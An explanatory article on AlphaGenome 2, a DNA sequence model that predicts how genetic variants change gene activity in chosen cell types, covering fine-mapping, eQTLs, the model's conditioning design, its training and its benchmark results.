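# AlphaGenome 2 and the search for the cells in which disease variants act

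## From a genetic association to a variant, a gene and a cell

Researchers have linked thousands of places in the genome to common diseases, but for most of them nobody knows which gene matters or in which cells. AlphaGenome 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind released on 11 November 2026, addresses this long-standing problem. It takes a stretch of DNA a million letters long and predicts how active the genes on it are in a chosen kind of cell, and how a change to the DNA would alter their activity. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) presents the model as a bridge between single-cell biology and human genetics.

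### Why a hit names a region

The ties come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). A variant is a position at which people's DNA differs, most often by a single letter, and a GWAS compares the frequency of millions of variants between people with and without a disease. Suppose 31% of the patients' chromosomes carry a T at some position, compared with 30% in everyone else. The odds of finding a T are then about 1.05 times as high among the patients. That gap could easily be due to chance in a small study, but not in a study of a million people. Researchers accept it as a finding if the probability of so large a gap arising by chance (the P value) is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent comparisons in one study.

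A tiny P value still does not mean that the T has any effect. Parents hand down chromosomes in long pieces, so a child who inherits the T usually inherits the letters around it. Geneticists call this tendency of nearby variants to be inherited together linkage disequilibrium. If one variant raises the risk of disease, the variants inherited with it become more common among patients too. The designers of GWAS relied on this from the start. *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* (Spain and Barrett, 2015) explains that a few hundred thousand well-chosen variants can stand in for most of the common variation in the genome, which made very large studies affordable. But a hit therefore points to a region, called a locus, and the causal variant (the one that itself changes biology) may be any of the many variants in it. For prostate cancer, *Making sense of GWAS* counts 727 variants in strong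 linkage disequilibrium with 77 reported hits.

Fine-mapping uses statistics to try to sort these candidates. As an invented example, a locus has seven variants, labelled A to G in their order along the chromosome. C has the lowest P value, so it is the lead variant. The causal variant is D, but the researchers don't know that.

| Variant | Correlation with C (r²) | Bayes factor (in ten thousands) | Posterior probability | Running total |
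|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.98 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| E | 0.94 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.90 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| F | 0.85 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| A | 0.78 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| G | 0.75 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The correlation r² runs from 0, for variants that people inherit independently, to 1, for variants that always occur together. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit if a variant is associated with the disease than if it is not. Assume that exactly one variant at the locus is causal, that the study covers all the candidates, and that none was more plausible than the others beforehand. The posterior probability that variant *i* is the causal one is then its share of the total evidence:

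$$P_i = \frac{BF_i}{\sum_j BF_j}$$

For D, that is 30 divided by 100, or 0.30. A 95% credible set is a list that contains the causal variant with at least 95% probability. To build one, we add variants, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes 0.95. C, D, E and B reach only 0.94, so the set also includes F and contains five of the seven candidates.

That is a modest gain, and C still looks better than D. The two variants are so tightly correlated that few people carry one without the other, and only those people help distinguish them. In this sample, the data favoured C by chance. More participants help, as do participants from populations with different patterns of linkage disequilibrium. The assumptions can also fail. If the study had not measured or inferred D, the probabilities would still add up to 1 across the other six variants, none of which is causal.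 A method that allows for only one causal variant can also give wrong results at a locus with two. Real credible sets range from a single variant to hundreds.

### How a variant outside genes acts

About 90% of GWAS variants lie in non-coding DNA, the roughly 98% of the genome that does not encode proteins (Lee and Mostafavi, 2025, *Missing regulatory effects on complex traits*). Such a variant leaves the protein itself unchanged, so it presumably affects how much of the protein a cell makes, and when.

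A variant usually affects a gene's activity through an enhancer, a stretch of non-coding DNA that raises the activity of a gene, sometimes a distant one. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short DNA sequences within the enhancer. The enhancer can then act on the start of its gene, often because the DNA folds and brings the two together, and the cell copies the gene into RNA more often. Changing one letter in such a sequence can make a transcription factor bind more or less strongly, which strengthens or weakens the enhancer and so raises or lowers the gene's activity.

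Spain and Barrett describe an example from Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. The variant is in a part of the gene *SMAD3* that does not code for protein, where some people have a C and others a T. The T prevents the transcription factor AP-1 from binding robustly, which disrupts *SMAD3*'s signalling pathway.

A variant in an enhancer has these effects only in cells that use the enhancer. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same DNA, but a liver cell and a neuron make different transcription factors and keep different stretches of DNA open to them (how open a stretch is is called its chromatin accessibility). A variant in an enhancer that only neurons use therefore has no effect in the liver. Geneticists have to know the cell type and often the cell state, meaning the condition a cell is in. A T cell responding to an infection uses enhancers that a resting T cell does not, and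 the same is true of macrophages, the immune cells in which a well-studied locus near the gene *ETS2* acts. Farh and colleagues, whose work Spain and Barrett review, fine-mapped loci for 21 autoimmune diseases. They found that 60% of the most likely causal variants were in enhancers, especially enhancers that switch on in stimulated T cells, and only 14% changed the coding sequence of a gene.

To explain a locus, researchers therefore have to find out which variant is causal, which gene it affects, whether it turns that gene up or down, and in which cell type or state it does so. The answers depend on one another. Suppose that D, at the invented locus, lies in an enhancer that the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas use, while C lies in DNA that stays closed in every cell. Knowing the cell would then let researchers tell C from D, which they could not do from the statistics.

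It is hard to identify which gene a variant acts through. Spain and Barrett warn that a gene's closeness to the lead variant is not substantive evidence that it is the causal gene. The direction of the effect also matters, because it determines whether a drug should block the gene's product or boost it. This direction can be hard to interpret even when the data look clear. Near the gene *IKZF3*, for example, one variant lowers the gene's activity and raises the risk of multiple sclerosis, while another raises the gene's activity but has no effect on the risk.

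### Type 2 diabetes: 1,289 signals and several kinds of cell

The Type 2 Diabetes Global Genomics Initiative, a consortium, pooled GWAS data from 2,535,601 people, of whom 428,452 had the disease and 39.7% were not of European ancestry. In *Genetic drivers of heterogeneity in type 2 diabetes pathophysiology* (2024), it reports 1,289 independent signals at 611 loci, an average of about two per locus. At the 145 new loci, most of the lead variants were common and had odds ratios below 1.05, so each barely changes a person's risk. Their value lies in what they could reveal about the biology of the disease, which requires answering all three questions for each of the 1,289 signals.

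The consortium also showed why studying a single cell type is not enough. It looked up how each of the 1,289 lead variants relates to 37 other measurements, such as fasting insulin, body fat and cholesterol, and grouped variants with similar profiles into eight clusters. It then used single-cell maps of 222 cell types from adult and fetal tissue and 106 from the brain to check in which cell types the DNA around each cluster's variants tends to be open.

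Two clusters, with 180 signals in total, reflect poor insulin release and were enriched in the hormone-producing cells of the pancreatic islets. A cluster of 45 signals, marked by insulin resistance and low body fat, was enriched only in fat cells. The obesity cluster (233 signals) was enriched in several kinds of neuron and some islet cells, and the metabolic syndrome cluster (166 signals) in cells from the walls of blood vessels. The body fat cluster (273 signals, about a fifth of the total) showed no clear enrichment in any cell type.

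This is good evidence that type 2 diabetes arises in several tissues. But enrichment analysis, like other methods that match whole traits to cell types, describes a group of signals on average, so it provides only weak evidence about any particular locus. A variant in the obesity cluster may act in a neuron, an islet cell or another kind of cell.

Fine-mapping alone rarely narrows a signal to a single variant. *Modeling islet enhancers using deep learning identifies candidate causal variants* (Hudaiberdiev, Taylor and colleagues) cites an earlier analysis of 898,130 people of European descent that found 403 signals for type 2 diabetes. Fine-mapping narrowed 18 of them to a single variant each, and adding data on which DNA is active in islets raised the number to 23.

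### What each laboratory method can settle

The most direct way to connect a variant with a gene is to collect a tissue from hundreds of donors, record each donor's variants and gene activity, and look for variants whose carriers have more or less of a gene's RNA. Such a variant is called an expression QTL, or eQTL. If the eQTL and the GWAS signal appear to stem from the same causal variant, researchers have evidence from human tissue of which gene is likely involved and whether more or less of its RNA goes with higher disease risk.

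Millions of eQTLs are known, but they account for only a minority of GWAS loci, fewer than geneticists expected. In *The missing link between genetic association and regulatory function*, Connally, Nazeen and colleagues (2022) called this gap "missing regulation". They suspected that standard tissue samples miss many of the relevant effects because these occur only in narrowly defined cell types or in states such as the response to a stimulus.

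Results for type 2 diabetes partly support them. In *Unravelling the molecular mechanisms causal to type 2 diabetes across global populations*, Bocher, Arruda and colleagues (2026) used eQTLs to estimate, for each tissue, whether raising a gene's activity raises or lowers the risk of the disease. Of the effects they found in seven tissues relevant to diabetes, 85% did not show up in blood. The effects found in whole pancreas and in isolated pancreatic islets overlapped little, although the islets are part of the pancreas. A whole-tissue sample averages over all its cells, which can hide the signal from a minority of them. Of the 328 genes with an effect in two or more tissues, only 28 had the same direction of effect throughout. Higher *HIBCH* activity, for example, was associated with slightly lower risk when measured in islets but higher risk when measured in the fat under the skin.

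The individual genes on that list are tentative, because most estimates rest on a single variant, and Bocher and colleagues replicated fewer than half of the estimates they could check in independent groups. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, but the data behind it are very uneven, with 31,684 European donors for blood, 446 for islets and 256 for the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite.

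There is also evidence that sampling more kinds of cell would not close the gap. Lee and Mostafavi discuss an experiment by Arthur and colleagues, who looked for eQTLs in stem cells and in heart and pancreas precursors grown from them, to catch effects that exist only early in development. They matched 540 of 5,192 GWAS loci to some molecular effect, but eQTLs specific to the early cells contributed to just 13 of the 540. Adding variants that alter chromatin accessibility or the chemical marks of active DNA helped more. It multiplied the matches by 2.3 compared with eQTLs alone, and the extra variants tended to lie farther from genes. The study was small, with a few hundred donors, but it suggests that part of the missing regulation consists of distant enhancers whose effects on their genes are too weak to detect in gene activity at present sample sizes, even in the right cell.

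Single-cell RNA sequencing solves the averaging problem by measuring gene activity in individual cells. Researchers can then sort the cells by type and search for eQTLs within each type. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe the remaining difficulties in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. These studies need large cohorts, such as the recent TenK10K, and most cover only the few tissues that are easy to obtain. It is much easier to collect blood from thousands of volunteers than pancreas or brain tissue. The studies also have little power for rare variants, because too few donors carry them. Linkage disequilibrium is still as much of a problem, because if people who carry D almost always carry C, then C will look like an eQTL as well.

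Experiments on DNA avoid that last problem because researchers can change one letter and leave its neighbours alone. In a reporter assay, they copy a short piece of DNA in two versions, attach each to a gene whose output is easy to measure, and put them into cultured cells. A massively parallel reporter assay does this for thousands of pieces at once. Near the gene *GLIS3*, fine-mapping had left two candidate variants for type 2 diabetes. Hudaiberdiev and colleagues cite earlier experiments in a line of mouse beta cells in which the two versions of one candidate, rs4237150, produced different levels of reporter output. This supports the variant, but the assay takes the DNA out of its native chromatin, the packaging that determines whether a cell would use it, and places it beside an artificial gene. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the result which gene the variant affects in a person,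 and an enhancer that works in the assay may be inactive in the body.

Editing the genome of living cells comes closest to a full answer. The researcher changes the letter in its natural place and measures which genes respond in the cell type of interest. But throughput is low, and Gayoso and colleagues note that editing can be applied only to a limited set of loci and to cell types that tolerate it. The cells also have to be in the right state, and the researcher has to know beforehand which cells to edit. At most loci, this is still unknown.

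Single-cell atlases such as the Human Cell Atlas are large public collections that record gene activity and open chromatin across much of the body. They cover the cell types that eQTL studies lack, but their small number of donors limits their use for genetics. An atlas of 200,000 cells from ten people provides 200,000 measurements for describing cell types but only ten for genetics, because all the cells of one donor carry essentially the same variants. A variant present on 10% of chromosomes would appear on about two of the twenty copies of that chromosome in the sample. Any comparison would then be between one or two people and the other eight or nine, and the two groups would also differ in age, health and medication.

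An atlas does, however, contain a lot of variation along the genome. One person's DNA has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and far more enhancers, each with its own sequence and each active in some cells but not others. A sequence-to-function model, a neural network that predicts molecular measurements from DNA sequence alone, can learn from these differences without needing differences between people. If it learns how sequence relates to the measurements well enough, it can predict the effect of changing one letter, even to a letter that no donor carried. It can also score C and D separately, because linkage disequilibrium is a property of populations and does not affect how a cell reads one strand of DNA.

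## How AlphaGenome 2 predicts a variant's effect in a chosen cell type

Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome 1 in June 2025. It was already a sequence-to-function model and could score C and D separately, but its weak point was telling similar cells apart. AlphaGenome 2 processes DNA in much the same way but takes the cell type as an input, and most of its other new abilities depend on that change.

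### AlphaGenome 1 and its fixed list of 5,930 tracks

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes up to a million letters of DNA (1 Mb) and predicts thousands of measurements along it. The input is this long because an enhancer can lie hundreds of thousands of letters from its gene, and a model that receives only one of the two cannot connect them. Avsec and colleagues found that 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer–gene pairs fit within 1 Mb.

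The model predicts tracks. A track is one type of measurement in one kind of sample, such as chromatin accessibility in lung tissue, with a value for every letter or short stretch of DNA. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* lists 5,930 human tracks for AlphaGenome 1, including 667 of RNA, 472 of chromatin accessibility and 1,617 of transcription factor binding. The model predicts all of them in parallel.

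Google DeepMind's tutorial *Quick start* scores a variant on chromosome 22 that changes an A to a C. A single request returns the predicted effect on each of the 37 genes in the surrounding 1 Mb, in each RNA track, for a total of 24,679 numbers. For colon tissue, the model predicts that the C lowers the activity of the gene *APOL4*. It also predicts that cells will skip one of the gene's exons, the segments that remain in the finished RNA.

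Having predictions for many cell types is convenient for a researcher who doesn't know where a variant acts. These predictions all come from one shared representation of the DNA, a list of values for each position that describes the patterns there and in the surrounding sequence. Small final layers, which the model's page on Hugging Face calls task-specific output heads, convert the representation into tracks. Because a neuron track and a T cell track use the same representation, only the heads can make them differ.

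Predicting all the tracks in parallel blurs the differences between closely related cell types. Suppose that resting and activated T cells agree at 95 of every 100 stretches of open DNA. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error over all the tracks. A DNA pattern that matters in most tissues affects the error on thousands of tracks, while one that matters only in activated T cells affects a handful. Because the representation has limited capacity, it tends to capture common patterns at the expense of rare ones, and the model can do well on both T cell tracks by predicting almost the same thing for each. But the other five stretches are where a variant could act in one state and not in the other. Gayoso and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that parallel prediction is efficient but leaves the model too little capacity to capture subtle differences.

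The training data made the problem worse because AlphaGenome 1 learned only from bulk measurements, which average over all the cells in a sample. These measurements came mainly from whole tissues and from cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing in culture. Murphy (2026), in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, lists the model's dependence on the cellular contexts in its training data as an important limitation. If nobody had measured a cell state, the model had no track for it, and adding one required further training.

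Some groups had already trained models directly on single-cell data, and others had given the model the cell type as an input. According to Gayoso and colleagues, neither approach alone had clearly improved much on AlphaGenome 1 or on Borzoi, an earlier model of the same kind. AlphaGenome 2 combines the two approaches and also changes where information about the cell enters the network.

### Three inputs and a shared backbone

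AlphaGenome 2 takes as input a DNA sequence of up to 1 Mb, a species (human or mouse) and a condition, which is a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state. The model handles one condition at a time. Users can choose from a catalogue of reference conditions, each tied to a standard term for a tissue or kind of cell, or create a condition from newly measured cells.

The network represents each condition as a list of 256 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers start out meaningless, and training adjusts them, along with the rest of the network, until the predictions for that condition match its measurements. Conditions that use their DNA in similar ways will therefore tend to have similar embeddings. The species has its own embedding, which the model adds to the condition's.

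The backbone, or main part of the network, resembles that of AlphaGenome 1. It is a variant of the U-Net, a design that compresses its input and then expands it. An encoder passes the DNA through layers that detect short patterns, such as the sequences that transcription factors bind, and shortens the sequence along the way. In AlphaGenome 1, each position at the end of the encoder represents 128 letters, so about a million letters become 8,192 positions.

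A transformer then lets these positions exchange information, so the network can relate an enhancer to a gene 400,000 letters away. Doing this letter by letter would take a great deal of computation. Finally, a decoder expands the result back to single letters. It also receives the encoder's earlier, more detailed signals through direct connections. These preserve the exact position of a binding site, which the network needs to predict the effect of changing one letter.

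### Where the condition enters

At each position, the network holds many numbers at once, one for each of its channels. As a rough picture, each channel records how strongly some pattern is present. Networks of this kind regularly normalise these numbers, which means bringing them to a common scale, for example by dividing them by their typical size. In AlphaGenome 2, the condition adjusts the signal immediately after this step:

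$$y_k = \gamma_k(c)\,\hat{x}_k + \beta_k(c)$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the normalised signal in channel *k* and *c* is the embedding of the condition and species. Small layers use *c* to compute a scale $\gamma_k$, which strengthens or weakens the channel, and a shift $\beta_k$, which raises or lowers it. This form of adaptive normalisation is called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM).

In an invented example, one channel responds to the binding site of a transcription factor that macrophages make and T cells do not, and a stretch of DNA with such a site gives a normalised signal of 2.0. For macrophages, the model has learned a scale of 0.9 and a shift of 0, so it passes on a signal of 1.8. For T cells, the scale is 0.1 and the shift is also 0, so it passes on only 0.2. Later layers therefore receive a clear sign of a working enhancer for macrophages and almost none for T cells, from the same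 DNA. In the real model, a channel rarely corresponds to just one protein, and the effect builds up over many layers.

The scale in AlphaGenome 2 always lies between −1 and 1. At the start of training, it is about 0.76 for every channel and every condition, and the shift is close to zero. The untrained model so treats all cell types alike, and training introduces differences only where they bring the predictions closer to the measurements.

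The model makes this adjustment in every block of the encoder, the transformer and the decoder. Some earlier models used the cell type only towards the end, which is called late conditioning. For example, *scooby* is a fine-tuned version of Borzoi with an added decoder that depends on where a cell lies on a map of single cells.

The difference matters because a late stage can use only what the earlier stages have kept. A late-conditioned model computes a representation $f(s)$ from a sequence $s$ before the condition $c$ comes in, then predicts some function $g(f(s), c)$. If a variant weakens a binding site that matters only in activated macrophages, and $f$ leaves out such sites because they help with few other predictions, then both versions of the sequence give the same $f(s)$. The predicted effect is then zero in every cell type, even activated macrophages. With early conditioning, the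 representation is $f(s, c)$, so the network can keep the site for macrophages and drop it for other cells. It can also connect an enhancer with different genes in different cells, because the condition affects the transformer too.

Gayoso and colleagues tested this by changing which parts of the model received the condition. Conditioning only the decoder or the output layers made the model barely better than one without any conditions. Most of the gain came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder. This is good evidence for the design and may explain why earlier conditioned models brought so little improvement, although those models also differed in data and size.

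This design requires AlphaGenome 2 to process a sequence again for each condition, whereas AlphaGenome 1 processes it once and returns predictions for every tissue. Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses but still suggest AlphaGenome 1 for scoring a variant in all tissues at once without choosing a condition.

### Outputs, measured and imputed

For a chosen condition, AlphaGenome 2 predicts most of the steps between DNA and finished RNA. The table groups its main outputs and shows how many human conditions had training data for each measurement, according to Google DeepMind.

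| Output | What it describes | Finest detail | Human conditions measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene activity, single-cell | Amount of RNA from each gene | Whole gene | 1,943 |
| RNA coverage, bulk | Amount of RNA from each position | 1 letter | 306 |
| Transcription starts (CAGE) | Where RNA copies begin | 1 letter | 268 |
| Chromatin accessibility, single-cell | How open the DNA is | 1 letter | 704 |
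| Chromatin accessibility, bulk (DNase-seq) | How open the DNA is | 1 letter | 330 |
| Chromatin accessibility, bulk (ATAC-seq) | How open the DNA is | 1 letter | 178 |
| Histone marks | Chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA | 128 letters | 221 |
| Transcription factor binding | Where these proteins attach | 128 letters | 181 |
| DNA methylation | Share of DNA copies with a methyl group at a site | 1 letter | 185 |
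| Splicing | How cells cut and join RNA | 1 letter | 227 |
| Contact maps | How often distant stretches of DNA meet | 2,048 letters | 73 |

AlphaGenome 2 adds predictions of DNA methylation. Cells attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to many of the places where a C is followed by a G, and active enhancers usually carry few of them. For splicing, AlphaGenome 2 predicts a separate set of probabilities for where RNA could be cut in each condition, while AlphaGenome 1 gave one set for all cell types. One minor output, a measurement of transcription starts called PRO-cap, is available only in AlphaGenome 1.

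As the last column shows, laboratories have measured some outputs in far more conditions than others. Single-cell gene activity is available for 1,943 human conditions, but contact maps for only 73. For transcription factor binding, the gaps are larger than the table shows. The model has 911 channels for this output, covering 778 transcription factors, and 181 human conditions have at least some binding data. That makes about 165,000 combinations of channel and condition, but the training data contained only 1,709 of them, or about 1%.

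AlphaGenome 2 can fill in, or impute, the missing measurements because its outputs are no longer tied to particular samples. AlphaGenome 1 had separate fixed outputs for a histone mark in the liver and the same mark in the lung. AlphaGenome 2 has one channel for the mark, which all conditions share, and the embedding determines whether the prediction is for liver or lung.

Suppose researchers have measured RNA and chromatin accessibility in a rare type of macrophage, but not H3K27ac, a histone mark typical of active enhancers. During training, the model learns an embedding for the macrophage from the RNA and accessibility data. It also learns from other conditions how H3K27ac relates to the sequence and the embedding. It can therefore predict H3K27ac in the macrophage from the sequence and the macrophage's embedding.

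How much to trust such a prediction depends on the data available for the condition. The software labels each track as observed, supported or exploratory. An observed track is one whose measurement was included in the training data. A supported track has no measurement, but the model can impute it from another kind of data for the same condition. Google DeepMind has not benchmarked the exploratory tracks and advises users to treat them as hypotheses.

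Even when an imputed track is good, its agreement with another prediction is much weaker evidence than agreement between two experiments. If a variant is predicted to open the DNA in the rare macrophage and also to increase H3K27ac there, both predictions come from the same network and the same embedding, so a mistake in the network or the embedding could affect both.

### Training data and the four stages

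AlphaGenome 2 learned from bulk measurements like those used for AlphaGenome 1, and from a large amount of single-cell data. Gayoso and colleagues collected 3,977 tracks of gene activity and chromatin accessibility from 36 human and mouse single-cell studies. These are pseudobulk tracks, which combine the readings of all cells of one type. A single cell yields too few readings to show reliably which enhancers are open. A few thousand cells of the same type yield enough, without mixing in other cell types as a bulk sample would. The methylation data cover 185 human conditions. For the final stage of training, the researchers used 107 million gene activity profiles of individual human cells.

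The training DNA came from the human and mouse reference genomes, the standard sequences for each species, so the model learned only from differences along the genome, not from differences between donors. eQTLs are therefore a demanding test, because the model has not memorised them.

In pre-training, the first of four training stages, the researchers trained eight copies of the model on the reference conditions. The copies had the same design but started from different random numbers, so each made somewhat different errors.

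The second stage, condition refinement, changed only the embeddings of the reference conditions and the layers that compute the scales and shifts. The models had already learned to recognise patterns in DNA, and this stage improved how they adapted those patterns to each kind of cell.

In the third stage, distillation, the eight models served as teachers for one new model, the student. The researchers made random changes to DNA sequences, averaged the eight teachers' predictions for each changed sequence, and trained the student to reproduce the average. Averaging cancels many of the errors peculiar to one teacher, and the student gains most of this benefit without the need to run eight models. Training on millions of letters of altered DNA also prepares the student to score variants, which requires predicting from sequences that differ from the reference genome. However, the student cannot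 correct an error that all eight teachers share, because it learns only from their average. The method came from AlphaGenome 1, for which Google DeepMind distilled 64 models into one, according to *Dark DNA Unveiled*.

The fourth stage, post-training, left the student unchanged and connected it to a second network that can describe cells outside the catalogue.

### Making a condition from newly measured cells

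Any catalogue of reference conditions leaves out many cells that matter in disease. A researcher may want predictions for macrophages taken from inflamed tissue, or for T cells taken a day after an infection. With earlier models, the researcher had to do fine-tuning, which requires enough data, computing power and expertise to retrain part of a network. AlphaGenome 2 needs only the cells' gene activity, measured by single-cell RNA sequencing.

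The second network, the cell encoder, makes this possible. It is part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it from the compressed version. This one compresses the activity of thousands of genes in a cell into a few hundred numbers. To allow an accurate reconstruction, those numbers have to capture the cell's most important features, such as its type and whether it is dividing or responding to a threat. Gayoso and colleagues trained the autoencoder on more than 100 million human cells.

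Its numbers were initially unusable by the sequence model, which had learned its own embeddings for conditions. In post-training, the researchers therefore trained a small two-layer network, the adapter, to convert these numbers into the sequence model's embeddings. They kept the sequence model frozen, so it retained all it had learned about DNA.

For example, a researcher who has sequenced 40 macrophages from an inflamed gut could submit their gene activity to the model. The cell encoder represents each cell as 256 numbers, and the adapter translates the encoder's output into a condition. The model uses this condition as it would one from the catalogue, to set the scales and shifts that the network applies to the DNA. No part of the model changes. A request can include up to 256 cells, a limit unrelated to the 256 numbers that represent each cell.

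The researcher gives the model data on the cells' gene activity, and it predicts how a variant would change that activity. She uses the same 40 cells for both versions of the DNA, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the variant. Her data also show which transcription factors the cells are making, and the model has learned how cells with similar profiles use their DNA.

The shortcut works only with human cells. Google DeepMind advises users to begin with a reference condition, which covers most needs, and warns that the model may fail to capture the variation in cells that differ substantially from its training data. The predictions researchers would most want, those for new cell states such as the response to a drug that no earlier study included, are therefore the ones they have least reason to trust. The encoder also uses only RNA data, so two groups of cells with nearly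 the same gene activity will get nearly the same condition, even if their chromatin differs. Their chromatin might differ if, for example, one group has recovered from an infection and is primed to respond faster to the next.

### Scoring a variant

To score a variant, AlphaGenome 2 makes two predictions for the same condition, one from the reference sequence and one from the same sequence with the variant's alternative letter substituted. The score is the difference between the two predictions.

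Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* sets out the calculation for each output. For single-cell gene activity, the model predicts the number of RNA copies that come from a gene per million copies in the cell. If this number is $E_{ref}$ with the reference letter and $E_{alt}$ with the alternative one, the score is:

$$\text{score} = \log(E_{alt} + 0.001) - \log(E_{ref} + 0.001)$$

The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 100 to 200. In base 2, a score of 1 means that activity doubles, and a score of −1 means that it halves. The tiny constant keeps the formula defined when a gene is silent and makes almost no difference for an active gene.

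In an invented example, some people carry a variant with an A in place of a G, near a gene that is equally active in two cell types.

| Condition | Predicted activity with G | Predicted activity with A | Ratio | Score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macrophage | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| T cell | 10 | 10.2 | 1.02 | 0.03 |

The model predicts that the A raises the gene's activity by 50% in macrophages but by only 2% in T cells. A researcher would take this as a reason to study the variant in macrophages. They could not have predicted the difference in the variant's effect from the gene's normal activity, which is 10 in both cell types.

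Other outputs can suggest a mechanism. For chromatin accessibility, the software adds up the predicted signal over the 501 letters centred on the variant (1,201 for single-cell data), once with each letter. It then adds 1 to each sum and takes the log₂ of their ratio. If the A raises the sum in macrophages from 40 to 90, the score is log₂(91/41), or 1.15. If the T cell signal stays near zero with either letter, the simplest explanation is that the A strengthens an enhancer that is active in macrophages but closed in T cells.

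The scores for gene activity, accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding and methylation are positive when the alternative letter raises the signal and negative when it lowers it. The scores for splicing and contact maps show only the size of the change. The software can also score short insertions and deletions. It first lines up the two sequences so that it compares the same positions.

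The model scores every gene in the window separately. At the invented diabetes locus, where fine-mapping favoured C over D by 0.41 to 0.30, a researcher could score both variants for each nearby gene, first in beta cells and then in other candidate cells. If D strongly lowered one gene's predicted expression in beta cells and C had no predicted effect in any of the cells, the comparison would suggest that D is the causal variant, as well as which gene it affects, in which direction and in which cell type.

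A variant can get a large score even when the gene is practically silent with either letter. If a gene's predicted activity rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the score is 1 in base 2, well above the 0.58 of the macrophage example. The software therefore offers a second set of scores for the level of activity itself, taken as the higher of the two predictions, which researchers can use to discard such cases. AlphaGenome 1 also ranked each score against those of common variants, so users could see whether 0.58 was unusual. AlphaGenome 2's documentation describes only raw scores, so users have to make that comparison themselves.

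A score also covers only the variant's direct, local effect. If the A raised the activity of a gene for a transcription factor, that factor might then switch on hundreds of genes on other chromosomes and push the macrophage into a different state. The model can predict the first step but would miss the later ones, because those genes lie outside the sequence it receives and it is given the same condition for both letters.

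## Tests against measured genetic effects in blood immune cells

Gayoso and colleagues compared AlphaGenome 2's scores with eQTLs from TenK10K, a project that measures how variants affect gene activity in blood cells.

### The TenK10K study

TenK10K aims to cover 10,000 donors and 50 million cells. For its first phase, researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 1,925 people, measured gene activity in more than 5 million of their blood cells, and sorted those cells into 28 immune cell types. An earlier project, OneK1K, had 982 donors and 1.27 million cells.

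Five million cells come to about 2,600 per donor, or an average of 93 per donor for each cell type. A donor may contribute only a handful of cells of a rare type, which makes the measurements for that type noisier and its eQTLs harder to find.

The researchers search for eQTLs one gene and one cell type at a time. In an invented example, 20% of the donors' chromosomes carry an A at some position. About 1,232 of the 1,925 donors then have no A, 616 have one and 77 have two. Suppose that a gene's average activity in their monocytes, a type of white blood cell, is 10 in the first group, 11 in the second and 12 in the third. The researchers test whether chance alone could easily produce such a trend. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases* reports 154,932 eQTLs involving common variants across the 28 cell types, an average of about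 5,500 per type.

Variants inherited together with the A will show much the same trend, so an eQTL needs fine-mapping just as a GWAS locus does.

### How eQTLs become a benchmark

To build a benchmark from fine-mapped eQTLs, researchers need a list of variants that probably affect a gene's expression and a list that probably do not. They commonly count a variant as causal if its posterior probability exceeds a high threshold, such as 0.9, and use variants with a very low posterior probability as controls. They often choose controls at roughly the same distances from a gene's start as the causal variants, because variants close to the start are more likely to be eQTLs and a model could otherwise score well just by ranking them higher.

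The model then scores every variant for its gene in the relevant cell type, and the researchers rank the variants by the size of the score. A good model puts the causal variants near the top. Researchers can pick every variant above a threshold and calculate precision, the share of the picks that are causal, and recall, the share of all causal variants that were picked.

A lower threshold includes more causal variants but also more controls. The table shows this trade-off for a benchmark with 1,000 causal variants. The middle row matches AlphaGenome 2's published result, and the other two rows are invented.

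| Threshold | Variants picked | Causal variants among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 102 | 100 | 98% | 10% |
| Medium | 333 | 300 | 90% | 30% |
| Low | 625 | 500 | 80% | 50% |

Comparing two models fairly requires fixing one of the two figures. Gayoso and colleagues fixed precision at 90% and compared recall.

### Results for causal variants and for direction

Gayoso and colleagues report that, at 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for AlphaGenome 1. At those rates, out of 1,000 causal variants, AlphaGenome 2 would find 300 and wrongly pick about 33 non-causal variants, while AlphaGenome 1 would find 160 and wrongly pick about 18.

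The comparison used a version of AlphaGenome 1 that Google DeepMind had fine-tuned on single-cell data. It was a stronger baseline than the public version, which had no outputs for many of the 28 cell types and would have been easy to beat. Because both models were trained on single-cell data, the gain is more likely to come from AlphaGenome 2's design. However, AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on a larger collection of cells, which may explain part of the gain.

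A second result concerns the direction of a variant's effect. In *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter*, Newzroom dot Africa (2026) reports 43% of "directional gene effects" for AlphaGenome 2 and 23% for the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1. These cannot be simple success rates, because random guessing would get about half the directions right.

The figures make more sense as a kind of recall, meaning the share of eQTLs for which the model's score is large enough to trust the direction it predicts. Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome 1 this way on bulk eQTLs. They found the score above which 90% of the predicted directions were correct, then counted the eQTLs that passed it. If the TenK10K test used the same standard, AlphaGenome 2 would give a usable direction for 430 of 1,000 eQTLs, and about 387 of those directions would be correct.

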